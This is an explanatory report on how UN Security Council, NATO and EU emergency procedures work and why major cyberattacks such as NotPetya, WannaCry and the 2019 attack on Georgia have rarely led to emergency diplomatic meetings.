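# Why major cyber incidents rarely trigger emergency diplomacy, and what that predicts for AI incidents

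## What is emergency diplomacy, and who can set it in motion?

Emergency diplomacy is when governments meet at short notice, usually at the United Nations, NATO or the European Union, about an event they think cannot wait for the next scheduled meeting. Ambassadors met within days after Russian drones crossed into Poland in September 2025. No such meeting followed the NotPetya malware, which spread from Ukraine through company networks around the world in June 2017 and did damage that the White House put at about ten billion dollars.

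Like NotPetya, most large cyberattacks have not triggered emergency diplomacy. This record is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because governments have begun to face harmful AI incidents, and a grave one would go to the same bodies under the same rules.

An *emergency meeting* means an unscheduled meeting of ambassadors, ministers or leaders, held in response to a single event and within about two weeks of it. This is a working definition, since neither the UN Security Council nor NATO has a formal category of that name. The *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the current guide to the Council's working methods, mentions "unscheduled or emergency meetings" only in passing, in a line about emailing other states and another about letting the country that asked for the meeting speak first. Diplomats use the word freely. In November 2016, the British and French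 representatives both called a session on Aleppo an emergency one, though the siege it discussed had lasted for months. NATO comes a little closer to a formal category. The terms its Council adopted in 1949 provided for "extraordinary sessions" at the request of any member invoking Article 4 or Article 5 of the treaty, but members now also hold meetings that they call extraordinary without invoking either.

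### How a Security Council meeting comes about

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms.

Chapter I of the UN Security Council's rules of procedure requires the president to call a meeting when any Council member requests one (Rule 2) or when a matter is referred to the Council under the UN Charter (Rule 3). Article 35 of the Charter lets any UN member state bring a dispute or dangerous situation to the Council's attention. The General Assembly can also refer a matter, as can the Secretary-General under Article 99. According to *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), a guide by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, states use Article 35 most often; Iran was the first to do so, in March 1946. A small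 country under cyberattack can therefore raise the matter without a seat on the Council. It also need not show that the attack is a *threat to the peace*, the Article 39 finding that opens the way to binding measures such as sanctions.

A Council member also doesn't need to put its request in writing. France and the United Kingdom obtained the Aleppo meeting without a published letter, and many meetings come about in this informal way, according to *France, United Kingdom call for meeting on Syria without formal request* (Sievers and Daws, 2017). Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws wrote a standard reference work on the Council's procedure and publish updates to it.

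The request goes to the Council's president, a post that rotates monthly among the members in English alphabetical order. The president consults the other members and then sets the time of the meeting, with wide discretion under Rule 1. It is less clear whether the president may quietly let a request drop. According to Security Council Report, presidents sometimes choose not to call a meeting when members disagree about it. Sievers and Daws (2019), in *20 May 2019 meeting on Ukraine, requested by Russia*, take the stricter view that a formal request leads to a meeting unless all the members agree that it should not, or no member cares enough to force a vote. The two accounts are consistent if a request lapses when its sponsor gives up. A sponsor that persists can at least get a vote on whether to meet.

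In May 2019, Russia asked the Security Council, one working day ahead, for a meeting on a new Ukrainian law about the state language. Six members wanted to postpone, mainly because the Ukrainian president's inauguration was on the same day. Indonesia, which held the presidency, convened the Council anyway, citing Rule 2. France, Germany, Poland and the United States objected as soon as the session opened, and the Council president put the agenda to a vote. Five members voted in favour, six voted against, and four abstained. The vote failed and the meeting ended, after the Russian representative had spoken for about nineteen minutes in all.

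Votes on whether to hold a Security Council meeting are procedural, so under Article 27 of the Charter they need nine of the fifteen votes and permanent members have no veto. Any seven members can therefore block a meeting by voting against it or abstaining. China voted against holding meetings on North Korea in 2015, 2016 and 2017. The December 2016 meeting, which nine members had requested, went ahead anyway.

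A resolution also needs nine votes, but here a negative vote from any permanent member defeats it. The great powers made this veto a condition of founding the UN, so that no decision on peace and security could pass without at least their acquiescence. An abstention does not count as a veto. In theory, a Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but the last to do so on that ground was Argentina, in 1960. When Russia vetoed a draft on Ukraine in 2014, no one in the Council raised the rule.

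Security Council statements are harder to agree on than resolutions in one respect, because they need the consent of all fifteen members. This applies both to presidential statements, which count as formal decisions, and to press statements, which do not. A government can therefore get a hearing fairly easily, but the Council may not issue any text afterward. A state that believes Russia or China attacked it knows this before it asks for a meeting, since either country can block a text.

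### Formal and informal meetings

Much of the Council's discussion takes place outside emergency meetings, in formats that differ in who may attend and what they can produce. The Council can adopt a resolution only in a *formal meeting*, which is normally public and leaves a verbatim record. Most formal meetings are briefings, in which UN officials report and members respond. An *open debate* is a scheduled formal meeting on a theme, in which states outside the Council may speak.

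The fifteen members meet in *closed consultations* in a room beside the chamber, with no official record and no outside states present. Under the agenda item generally known as "any other business", a member can raise something that is not on any programme. This gives a worried government an easy way to have friends on the Council mention its problem. In April 2024, according to the UN Security Council (2024), members held 29 public meetings and nine rounds of consultations, and discussed one issue under "any other business".

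An *Arria-formula meeting* is an informal gathering that Council members can host without anyone's permission. Other members may stay away, and the meeting produces no Council decision. It is named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who in March 1992 invited colleagues to hear a Bosnian priest describe the violence in his country, because no official format would have admitted the priest. In March 2018, after a procedural vote blocked a briefing on human rights in Syria, members quickly organised an Arria-formula meeting to replace it.

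The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, can hold an *emergency special session*. Its 1950 resolution "Uniting for Peace" provides for one when a veto has kept the Security Council from acting. A majority of UN members or any nine members of the Council can call the session. The Council vote is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. The Council called a session this way in February 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, although Russia voted against it. In these sessions the Assembly can only make recommendations. The tenth, on Israeli actions in the occupied Palestinian territory, began in 1997 and has been resumed repeatedly, so the word "emergency" in the name is a poor guide to how quickly governments met.

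### NATO: consultation and defence

The *North Atlantic Council* is NATO's main decision-making body. Every member has a seat, the Secretary General chairs it, and decisions are made by consensus. According to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)* (2024), ambassadors meet at least once a week, ministers several times a year and heads of government occasionally, and decisions have the same force whichever level makes them.

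Under Article 4 of the treaty, the allies agreed to consult whenever any one of them believes that a member's territory, independence or security is under threat. One government's opinion is enough to request consultations, and other members cannot vote the request down because the Council does not vote. The allies need consensus only if they then want to act together.

NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* (2025) lists nine invocations of the article between 1949 and September 2025, none of them over a cyberattack. Türkiye made five, over Iraq, Syria and terrorism. Russia's conduct prompted the other four: a request by Poland in 2014, a joint request by eight countries on the day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and separate requests by Poland and Estonia in September 2025.

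*Article 5* treats an armed attack on one NATO member as an attack on all. It requires an actual armed attack, and the allies must agree by consensus that it applies. Each ally must then help the victim but chooses how, with or without force. According to Belfer Center's *NATO's Article 5 Explained*, the article has been used only once. On 12 September 2001, the allies agreed that it would apply if the previous day's attacks on the United States had come from abroad. They concluded on 2 October, after briefings on the investigation, that the attacks had. The treaty does not define "armed attack", and the allies could by consensus apply the term to a cyberattack.

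Article 4 is easy to invoke on paper, but allies discourage its use. Fox News' *Concerns grow over Russian incursions into NATO airspace* cites officials who said Secretary General Mark Rutte had argued with Estonia's prime minister over the 2025 request. He reportedly said the article would soon lose its effect if members invoked it for every violation of sovereignty, including cyberattacks. On 20 November 2026, three Russian cruise missiles fell in south-eastern Poland, according to Naharnet's *Poland urges NATO to destroy Russian missiles and drones* (2026). Poland had planned to invoke Article 4 but settled for an extraordinary meeting without it, according to Kommersant's *Rapporteur* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news outlet Rapporteur. Unnamed sources told the outlet that Rutte's office had urged members not to request such consultations too often. This evidence is second-hand,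 but it agrees with the officials' account from 2025. If armed missiles landing on a member's territory do not lead to an Article 4 request, a request over malware looks much less likely.

### The European Union

The EU has several overlapping instruments. Its *integrated political crisis response* arrangements let the country that chairs the Council of the EU (the ministers' body) bring together governments, EU institutions and experts for anything from sharing information to full political coordination. *Article 42.7* of the Treaty on European Union, a mutual defence clause, requires members to aid any member that is the victim of armed aggression on its territory. France invoked it after the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris. *Article 222* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is wider. It covers terrorist attacks and natural or man-made disasters, so it is the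 clause most likely to fit an industrial or technological accident.

Article 30 of the Treaty on European Union lets a single government ask the EU's foreign policy chief for an extraordinary session of ministers within 48 hours when foreign or security policy needs a rapid decision. Defence ministers nevertheless discussed a new emergency consultation mechanism on 28 September 2026. The Insider's *EU weighs NATO Article 4-style mechanism to coordinate response to hybrid attacks* (2026) reports that the mechanism is modelled on NATO's Article 4, and that the foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, wants it to cover hostile acts short of armed aggression. Petar Tanev, an expert on EU policy, compared the idea to an alarm button. Since governments already have the legal power to call ministers together, the ministers probably want a recognised signal more than a new right.

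### Attribution and the response ladder

*Attribution* means establishing who carried out an attack, and also the separate decision to say so publicly. A government can be confident of the culprit and still keep quiet, to protect its intelligence sources or avoid a quarrel. The rules for calling a meeting require neither kind of attribution. A state can bring a "situation" to the Security Council without naming a culprit, and a NATO member can call for talks under Article 4 if it feels threatened. Attribution becomes an obstacle under Article 5, as the three weeks between the allies' two decisions in 2001 illustrate.

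Governments can respond to an incident in many ways without holding a meeting. A six-step scale, the *response ladder*, makes the cases comparable.

| Step | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical help only | In December 2021 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies publish joint advice on a flaw in Log4j, a common software component, as attackers exploit it worldwide |
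| 2 | One government's statement | In September 2026 Germany accuses Russia of organising an attack at Leipzig airport, where a drone with a detonator had turned up near a Ukrainian cargo plane |
| 3 | Collective statement or sanctions | In March 2020 Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly blame Russian military intelligence for cyberattacks on Georgia |
| 4 | Discussion in a scheduled or informal meeting | The same month, Security Council members discuss those attacks under "any other business" |
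| 5 | Emergency meeting | On 23 September 2025 the North Atlantic Council meets at Estonia's request, four days after three Russian fighter jets violated its airspace |
| 6 | Treaty defence clause invoked | In 2001 NATO's members invoke Article 5 after the attacks of 11 September |

Steps one to four make up a *routine response*, in which governments handle an incident through standing channels. An incident is ranked by the highest step that any response to it reached, and governments need not take the steps in order. The Georgian case reached two steps in one day. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* describes how the three countries raised the attacks in the closed session of 5 March 2020 and then issued their joint statement to the media; Russia denied the charge and said there was no evidence for it. The hackers had struck in October 2019, more than four months earlier, so the discussion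 would have failed the two-week test even if members had called a special session for it.

The ladder ranks responses by their form rather than their force. Sanctions, at step three, may hurt an attacker more than an emergency meeting that ends without an agreed text. Article 4 belongs at step five because it commits the allies only to talk.

The boundary between steps four and five is the hardest to draw, especially at NATO, where the North Atlantic Council meets every week and can take up an event within days without calling an unscheduled meeting. On Wednesday 12 August 2026, the Council discussed airspace violations in Poland and Romania and a run of drone incidents (NATO, 2026). No member had invoked Article 4 (Grosswald, *NATO Calls the Poland and Romania Airspace Violations Evidence*, 2026), and the allies were dealing with several events at once. The discussion belongs at step four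 under the definition of an emergency meeting, although a Pole or a Romanian might reasonably have called it an emergency.

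## When has the UN Security Council met over a cyberattack?

The Security Council has often discussed cyber threats in general, but it has almost never met over a particular attack. In March 2020, members privately discussed a hacking operation against Georgia that had occurred more than four months earlier. In September 2024, the Council held an emergency meeting after pagers and radios exploded across Lebanon, which the Lebanese government described as a cyberattack. No government appears to have obtained an emergency meeting over an attack that harmed only computers and the services that depend on them.

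### Meetings on cyber threats in general

Cybersecurity reached the Council partly through its work on terrorism. In February 2017, while Ukraine held the presidency, members adopted resolution 2341 on protecting critical infrastructure, such as power and transport systems, from terrorist attacks. Nine years later, it was still the only Council resolution to mention "cybersecurity", according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). The resolution does not deal with governments that hack one another.

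Council members have discussed cybersecurity as a subject in its own right mostly in informal meetings. Spain and Senegal hosted the first, an informal "Arria-formula" meeting, in November 2016. From then until the end of 2025, Security Council Report lists 23 meetings on technology, including 13 Arria-formula meetings and nine formal ones. Many were about AI, peacekeeping equipment or online hate speech. The table shows the ten that dealt mainly with cyber threats, plus the closed discussion of Georgia, which is not among the 23.

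| Date | Format | Convenors | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2016 | Arria-formula | Spain, Senegal | Cybersecurity and international peace | Discussion only |
| 5 March 2020 | Closed, "any other business" | Estonia, UK, US | The attack on Georgia | Joint press statement by the three convenors, no Council text |
| 22 May 2020 | Arria-formula | Estonia with four other states | Preventing conflict and helping states defend themselves | Discussion only; Russia boycotted it |
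| 26 August 2020 | Arria-formula | Indonesia with Belgium, Estonia, Viet Nam | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Discussion only; members split over how the law of war applies |
| 29 June 2021 | Open debate | Estonia | Peace and security in cyberspace | Draft presidential statement failed |
| 20 December 2021 | Closed Arria-formula | Estonia, UK | Protecting civilians from cyberattacks | Discussion only |
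| 25 May 2023 | Arria-formula | Albania, US | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Discussion only; Russia blocked the UN webcast |
| 4 April 2024 | Arria-formula | South Korea with Japan, US | Evolving cyber threats | Discussion only |
| 20 June 2024 | Open debate | South Korea | Evolving cyber threats | No Council text |
| 8 November 2024 | Formal briefing | US with six other members | Ransomware attacks on hospitals | No Council text |
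| 14 January 2025 | Arria-formula | US | Commercial spyware | Discussion only |

The dates of these meetings depended far more on who was on the Council than on when attacks happened. In May 2017, the *ransomware* WannaCry (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) hit more than 250,000 computers in over 150 countries within a day. These figures come from Stéphane Duguin, head of the CyberPeace Institute, a Swiss non-governmental organisation, in the official record of the UN Security Council's *9662nd meeting* (2024). NotPetya followed in June 2017, but Security Council Report lists no technology meeting in 2017 or 2018. Estonia joined the Council for 2020 and 2021 with cybersecurity among its priorities, and it organised or helped organise all five of the discussions in the table from those years.

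Estonia's open debate in June 2021 was the Council's first formal meeting on cyber threats. Speakers mostly restated positions governments had already worked out in the General Assembly, and gave less attention to what the Council itself might do. Estonia also drafted a presidential statement that, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council and Cyber Threats, an Update*, acknowledged that malicious cyber activity posed a threat to international peace and security. Some members worried that a Council text would interfere with negotiations in the Assembly, but the draft finally failed because of a paragraph on how international law applies in cyberspace.

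South Korea's debate in June 2024 was more concrete. Almost 70 speakers took part, and many described attacks on their own countries or explained how hacking affects work already on the Council's agenda, such as sanctions. Secretary-General António Guterres said this was only the second formal meeting on the subject. The Council again adopted no text. The Council's one statement devoted to technology, which Switzerland drafted and members adopted in October 2024, is about scientific developments in general. Members agreed to it only after removing passages that would have made scientific advice part of the Council's regular work.

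Even informal meetings faced opposition. Russia boycotted Estonia's meeting in May 2020, a day after Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States skipped Russia's meeting on Crimea. In May 2023, Russia objected to the UN webcasting a meeting hosted by Albania and the United States. One objection can block a webcast, so the hosts planned to stream the meeting on the US mission's YouTube channel, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on "The Responsibility and Responsiveness of States to Cyberattacks"* (2023). Russia's objection was the fifth of its kind by a Council member in two months, so its reasons may have had little to do with cybersecurity.

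The Council did not hold a third open debate on cyber threats in 2025, when members gave more of their attention to AI. On 30 March 2026, a permanent General Assembly forum on cybersecurity held its first meeting, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). Governments that want to keep the subject out of the Council can now also point to this forum. Members still disagreed about technology in September 2026, when the Council marked 25 years since the 11 September attacks. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after tense talks that were partly about new wording on technology.

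### Georgia, 2019 to 2020

On 28 October 2019, hackers attacked several Georgian web-hosting companies and, through them, their customers. The websites of the president's office, courts, city councils and media outlets displayed a photograph of former president Mikheil Saakashvili captioned "I'll Be Back", according to Civil.ge's *Georgia Accuses Russia’s GRU of October Cyberattack*. The attack took more than 2,000 websites and the national television station offline, according to ERR News' *Estonia raises cybersecurity issues at UN for first time*.

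The Georgian government said little at first. The interior ministry said the next day that the attack could have come from inside the country or from abroad, according to GRASS, a Georgian non-governmental organisation. The following day, the minister told journalists that cybercrime happened in every country. Other senior officials made no statements.

On 20 February 2020, Georgia publicly blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, for a cyberattack on the country. Estonia, the United Kingdom, the United States and about 20 other governments made the same accusation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre attributed the attack to the GRU "with the highest level of probability" (*UK condemns Russia's GRU over Georgia cyber-attacks*, 2020).

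Georgia's ambassador wrote to the Council's president the next day. He called on the international community to react appropriately but did not ask for a meeting. Georgian diplomats then approached some Council members informally. According to Security Council Report, members seem to have considered an open briefing first. They settled on a closed discussion under "any other business", apparently because of the scale of the attack and wider reservations about holding an open meeting.

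Members discussed the attack on 5 March 2020, 129 days after it happened. They adopted no text, opened no investigation and made no finding about who was responsible. Afterwards Estonia's ambassador, Sven Jürgenson, read reporters a joint statement with the United Kingdom and the United States. The three governments called the attack part of a long-running Russian campaign against Georgia, according to Civil.ge's *At UN Security Council, Estonia, UK, U.S. Condemn Russian Cyberattack on Georgia* (2020). Russia's foreign ministry rejected the accusations as "unfounded and politically driven", according to SecurityWeek's *US, UK and Estonia Accuse Russia of Cyber Attack on Georgia*.

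Estonia said this was the first time the Council had officially discussed cyberattacks as a separate issue, and its foreign minister, Urmas Reinsalu, called it historic. The Council had not previously taken up a specific cyberattack on one country. Because the discussion was closed, the public account of it came from the three convenors' statements to the press.

Most of the delay occurred before anyone approached the Council. Georgia took 115 days to name a culprit, and the discussion followed two weeks later. If Georgia had accused Russia within a week of the attack, the Council could have discussed it within about three weeks. Members moved faster over the oil tanker *Mercer Street*, which a drone struck off Oman on 29 July 2021. Liberia, Romania and the United Kingdom wrote on 3 August that Iran was "highly likely" to be responsible, and members discussed the attack on 6 August, also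 under "any other business".

### Costa Rica and the governments that only wrote letters

Governments sometimes write to the Council or the Secretary-General about cyberattacks they have suffered. Albania reported in September 2022 that it had broken off diplomatic relations with Iran over an attack on government systems. In 2023, Iran blamed Israel and the United States for the much earlier damage from Stuxnet, malware aimed at its nuclear facilities. Syria complained in March 2025 of repeated cyberattacks by armed groups. Russia opposes regular Council meetings on the subject, but it wrote to the Secretary-General in April 2024 to accuse other states, mainly the United States, of organising more than 12 million cyberattacks on its election commission's website.

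Governments are cautious in the legal claims they make in these letters. Few invoke Article 39, and none claims to have suffered an armed attack in the examples that Security Council Report gives. They have also generally not asked the Council to meet about the incident, though they could do so without stretching the law. Article 34 of the Charter allows the Council to investigate situations that might lead to international friction, and many of these cases could qualify.

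In 2022, a series of ransomware attacks hit Costa Rica's government and financial institutions, and the government declared a national emergency. Costa Rica probably did not ask the Security Council to meet, but the only evidence is that no request has come to light. Security Council Report mentions no Costa Rican letter or request to the Council, though it gives examples of such letters rather than a full list.

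Costa Rica did speak about the attacks two years later, at meetings that South Korea had convened for other reasons. In April 2024 Costa Rica called for a universal legal standard, under the law of war, to protect small states from cyberattacks that disable civilian infrastructure, according to the Stimson Center (2024), a research institute in Washington. It was also one of 50 states from outside the Council invited to the open debate in June. Its representative said there that the country still felt the long-term effects on health care, social security and finance, according to the UN's summary, *Digital Breakthroughs Must Serve Betterment of People, Planet, Speakers Tell Security Council*.

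### Cyber operations in larger crises

The Council hears about cyber operations at emergency meetings when they are part of a larger crisis. The most important case is Lebanon, where communication devices exploded on 17 and 18 September 2024, killing civilians and injuring so many people that hospitals struggled to cope. Lebanon asked for an emergency meeting, and Algeria, then a Council member, pressed for one. The Council met on 20 September under its existing agenda item on the Middle East.

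Lebanon alleged that a large-scale cyberattack had set off the devices remotely, and several Council members said that malicious use of digital technology could do direct physical harm. Unexpectedly, Russia encouraged Lebanon to establish what had happened and avoid escalation by using a UN directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, which governments had set up through the General Assembly.

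This meeting reached step five of the response ladder, so it counts as an emergency meeting over a cyberattack if one accepts Lebanon's description. But it is a doubtful example, because explosions killed and injured the victims, whatever signal set them off, and Israel and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah had been exchanging fire for months. This case therefore gives a government no reason to expect the same response if a cyberattack only disables its hospitals' computers.

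In January 2026, the Council held an emergency meeting on a US military operation in Venezuela. The Stimson Center says cyber operations "reportedly played a supporting role" in that operation but gives no details. A military operation by one state in another is reason enough for a meeting, and there is no sign that the cyber element affected the decision to hold one.

Something similar happened when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Malware called AcidRain attacked the satellite internet service that Ukraine used. The attack also cut off a German energy company's remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines and affected thousands of subscribers in six EU countries. In peacetime, it would have been one of the best candidates yet for a Council meeting about a cyberattack alone, but the invasion overshadowed it. Duguin was still citing the AcidRain attack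 in June 2024 to explain to the Council why such attacks matter.

### The dispute over the Council's role

A large group of governments wants the Council to do more. At the June 2024 debate, South Korea delivered a joint statement on behalf of 63 states and the EU, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its own statement, South Korea proposed regular reports on how cyber threats affect international security, attention to these threats under existing agenda items, and meetings on malicious activity. Germany suggested that the Council could investigate cyber conflicts and help settle them. At the Arria-formula meeting two months earlier, Slovenia had argued that the Council should treat a cyber incident that worsens a conflict as it would a conventional threat.

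Albania and the United States had gone further in the paper they prepared for their 2023 meeting, *The responsibility and responsiveness of States to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Albania's Mission to the UN). They wanted the Council to identify and condemn unlawful conduct. They also argued that a state may endanger stability by failing to act against hackers on its own territory. By that argument, attacks by criminals, including most ransomware attacks, could also fall within the Council's remit.

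Russia takes the most restrictive position. It argues that all UN members take part in the General Assembly's work on cybersecurity, and that moving the subject to the Council would exclude every state without a seat. It also says that nobody has settled which cyberattacks directly threaten international peace. In Russia's view, until governments can reliably establish who is behind an attack, a Council discussion may become "another exchange of unsubstantiated allegations". Russia has an interest in keeping the subject out of the Council, since Western governments regularly accuse it of cyberattacks. But attribution is difficult, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, has also raised this as a risk.

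China and Russia also argue that if governments agree a cyberattack can be an armed attack under Article 51 of the Charter, which covers self-defence, states may use that to justify military action or sanctions. France, the United Kingdom and the United States hold that a cyberattack can qualify if its scale and effects match those of a conventional attack. This disagreement makes any Council text on international law in cyberspace hard to negotiate.

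Other sceptics have narrower objections. Egypt does not want the Council to legislate for all states. Brazil fears that a second forum would make consensus harder to reach in the Assembly, but it accepts that the Council may have to respond to "specific cyber incidents that have tangible impacts on peace and security". In April 2024 China welcomed an active Council role, but that November it called ransomware attacks on hospitals a "highly specialized and technical" matter that would be better discussed elsewhere.

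Egypt and Brazil are therefore mainly concerned with who writes the rules. An emergency meeting after a serious attack would not involve writing rules, and Brazil's stated position does not rule one out. The dispute helps explain why the Council has no agreed text on cybersecurity, but it explains the lack of emergency meetings less well.

### Does the veto explain the record?

The permanent members, which can veto resolutions, are among the states that others most often accuse of hacking. The veto does not apply to the vote on whether to meet, so it could explain the lack of meetings only indirectly, by convincing governments that requesting a meeting would be pointless.

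That is probably not the main reason, because it does not discourage requests over other kinds of incident. The Council met over the US operation in Venezuela, although the United States could have vetoed any resolution. Poland obtained an emergency meeting on 12 September 2025, two days after drones crossed into its airspace, although Russia, which it held responsible, could block any text. Poland can hardly have expected a resolution, but it evidently thought a public hearing was worth having without one. A victim of a cyberattack could also want a public hearing.

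Albania's case supports the same conclusion. In 2022 it accused Iran, which has no veto. Albania held a Council seat that year and could have requested a meeting, but it sent a letter and appears not to have asked for more. Russia might have vetoed a resolution to protect Iran, but Albania would still have had a meeting.

In Georgia's case, Council members chose a closed discussion before anyone put a meeting to a vote. If the three convenors had insisted on an open briefing, seven reluctant members could have blocked it without a veto. Estonia's 2021 draft was a presidential statement, which any of the fifteen members could block, including the ten that have no veto.

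The veto has had one clear effect on the Council's cyber work, over North Korea. A panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on the country had investigated about 60 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023. Shortly before the Arria-formula meeting of April 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, ending the Council's most sustained investigation of state hacking. South Korea's foreign minister told the Council at the open debate in June that the panel no longer existed. Emergency meetings on cyberattacks are rare because governments have hardly ever asked for one, not because of the veto.

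## What has NATO done when members were hit by cyberattacks?

NATO has held since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, its collective defence clause. No ally has invoked Article 5 or requested consultations under Article 4 over a cyberattack. There is no public record of the North Atlantic Council holding an emergency meeting over an attack that harmed only computers. Allies have issued statements of solidarity and offered technical help, and some have jointly named the attacker, usually months later.

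This is more surprising at NATO than at the Security Council. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, the governments that allies most often accuse of hacking, are not NATO members, and any member can request consultations without the others' agreement.

### How the threshold developed

NATO leaders first mentioned cyberattacks in a summit declaration in 2002, according to *Cyber attacks and Article 5*, Prucková's note for the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. For some years the alliance treated them as a technical matter. It adopted its first cyber defence policy in 2008, less than a year after a wave of attacks on Estonian websites.

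In the *Wales Summit Declaration* of September 2014, NATO members made cyber defence part of collective defence, on the ground that a cyberattack could harm a modern society as much as a conventional attack. They left the North Atlantic Council to decide, case by case, when to invoke Article 5 over a cyberattack. Prucková points out that this wording assumes a cyberattack could trigger Article 5 and leaves open only when. The members set no minimum for deaths, costs or length of disruption.

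For the next seven years, most analysts assumed that a single attack would have to be as destructive as a conventional strike to count as an armed attack. In June 2021, the allies added in NATO's *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021) that the impact of "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might "in certain circumstances" amount to an armed attack. Under this idea, called *cumulative effects*, many small attacks may together count as one large one. In Defense One's *When Does a 'Cyber Attack' Demand Retaliation?*, NATO's press office said that the word "cumulative" was deliberate, and that several minor incidents by the same attacker can have the same impact as one destructive attack. It denied that this lowered the threshold, since NATO had never defined one.

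A year later, in the *2022 Strategic Concept* (2022), NATO's main statement of strategy, leaders agreed that a "single or cumulative set of malicious cyber activities" could reach the level of an armed attack. They dropped the earlier qualifiers "significant" and "in certain circumstances", though the Council would still decide. They repeated the point at the Vilnius summit in 2023.

NATO leaders have not clarified the threshold at which a cyberattack would trigger Article 5 since then. At The Hague in 2025, they treated cyber defence as spending that would count towards a new resilience target of 1.5 percent of GDP, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO vows defense spending boost, names Türkiye next summit host*. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, issued on 8 July 2026, reaffirmed Article 5 and mentioned hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts that mix military, cyber and covert means,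 but did not discuss the threshold. This is probably because the declaration is short. It has six clauses, compared with nearly forty in 2024, according to Dublin City University's *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026). A Council statement five days later condemned Russian cyber activity but did not clarify the threshold either.

### When does a cyberattack count as an armed attack?

Article 5 rests on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Neither treaty defines "armed attack". In 1986 the International Court of Justice, ruling on US support for rebels in Nicaragua, held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that their *scale and effects* distinguish them from lesser uses of force such as a frontier incident.

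To apply this test to a cyberattack, lawyers look at its results rather than its method. They ask how many people and places it affected, how badly, and for how long, and then whether a conventional attack with the same results would count as an armed attack. If hackers opened the gates of a dam and drowned the people below, most lawyers would call it an armed attack, because bombing the dam would be one. Copying a ministry's emails would not qualify, nor would a brief outage of services that people can do without.

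The hard cases lie between these, such as an attack that shuts down a country's banks for weeks without injuring anyone or breaking any equipment. The *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding guide to international law on cyber operations that the CCDCOE sponsored, reports that its experts agreed on the scale-and-effects test but disagreed about such a case.

Observers also disagree about how severe a cyberattack must be to trigger Article 5. In The Hill's *When would a cyberattack trigger a NATO response?*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, says he would expect to see permanent destruction of critical infrastructure, casualties and loss of life. Yet according to Prucková, NATO has acknowledged that attacks like those on Estonia in 2007, which killed nobody and destroyed little, could lead to Article 5 today. Practice fits Lewis's view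 better, since Albania decided not to ask for Article 5 after the 2022 attack, which was more destructive than those on Estonia.

Even if an attack met the legal test, the allies would still have to agree to act. Melissa Griffith of Johns Hopkins University told The Hill that the more pressing question is what the victim and the alliance would gain and risk by invoking the article.

NATO officials deliberately keep the threshold for invoking Article 5 vague. An attacker who knew the threshold could stay just below it. A spokesperson at the Wales summit told journalists that the ambiguity could itself be a deterrent, according to IBTimes UK's *Nato Summit 2014* (2014). Jens Stoltenberg, secretary general from 2014 to 2024, said that NATO did not want to give an adversary the "privilege" of knowing exactly what would trigger Article 5.

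Lewis's second reason is that a government that announces a line must act when someone crosses it or lose credibility. Vague wording is also easier for 32 governments to agree on. Before the 2021 summit, France and the United Kingdom had publicly accepted that small attacks can add up, but it was unclear how the other members understood "cumulative", according to Defense One.

### Five major attacks

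In the table, attribution time runs from the first day of the attack to the day a NATO member's government or one of its ministers first publicly accused another state. The last column gives the highest step on the response ladder reached in response to the cyberattack itself.

| Attack | What it hit | Estimated damage | Days to attribution | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, from 27 April 2007 | Websites of government, banks and media | No national total; about $1 million at the largest bank | 4 | 4: discussion in a scheduled meeting |
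| WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | Computers in over 150 countries, including English hospitals | From hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion | 168 | 3: collective statement, sanctions |
| NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | Ukrainian institutions, then multinational companies | About $10 billion | 233 | 3, arguably 4 |
| Viasat, 24 February 2022 | Satellite internet in Ukraine and across Europe | No public total; tens of thousands of modems disabled | 75 | 3: collective statement |
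| Albania, 15 July 2022 | Government servers and online public services | No public total; "minimal" compared with the attackers' aims, according to the prime minister | 54 | 3: collective statement, sanctions |

**Estonia.** In April 2007, the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and riots followed. For about three weeks, attackers flooded Estonian websites with so much traffic that users could not reach them. Foreign Minister Urmas Paet accused the Kremlin on 1 May, but the defence minister later conceded he could not be certain the Russian government had directed the attacks. A court fined one local student for taking part. NATO sent specialists to Tallinn, and allied defence ministers discussed the attacks at a scheduled meeting in June.

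The WannaCry ransomware spread by itself between computers that lacked a Microsoft security update. In England, the health service cancelled thousands of appointments, and the health department later estimated the cost at £92 million. A British researcher largely stopped the outbreak on the first day by registering a web address that the malware checked before it ran. By the time diplomats could have met, hospitals mainly needed technical help. A British minister blamed North Korea in October 2017, and the United States did so formally on 19 December, with support from several other governments. North Korea denied it.

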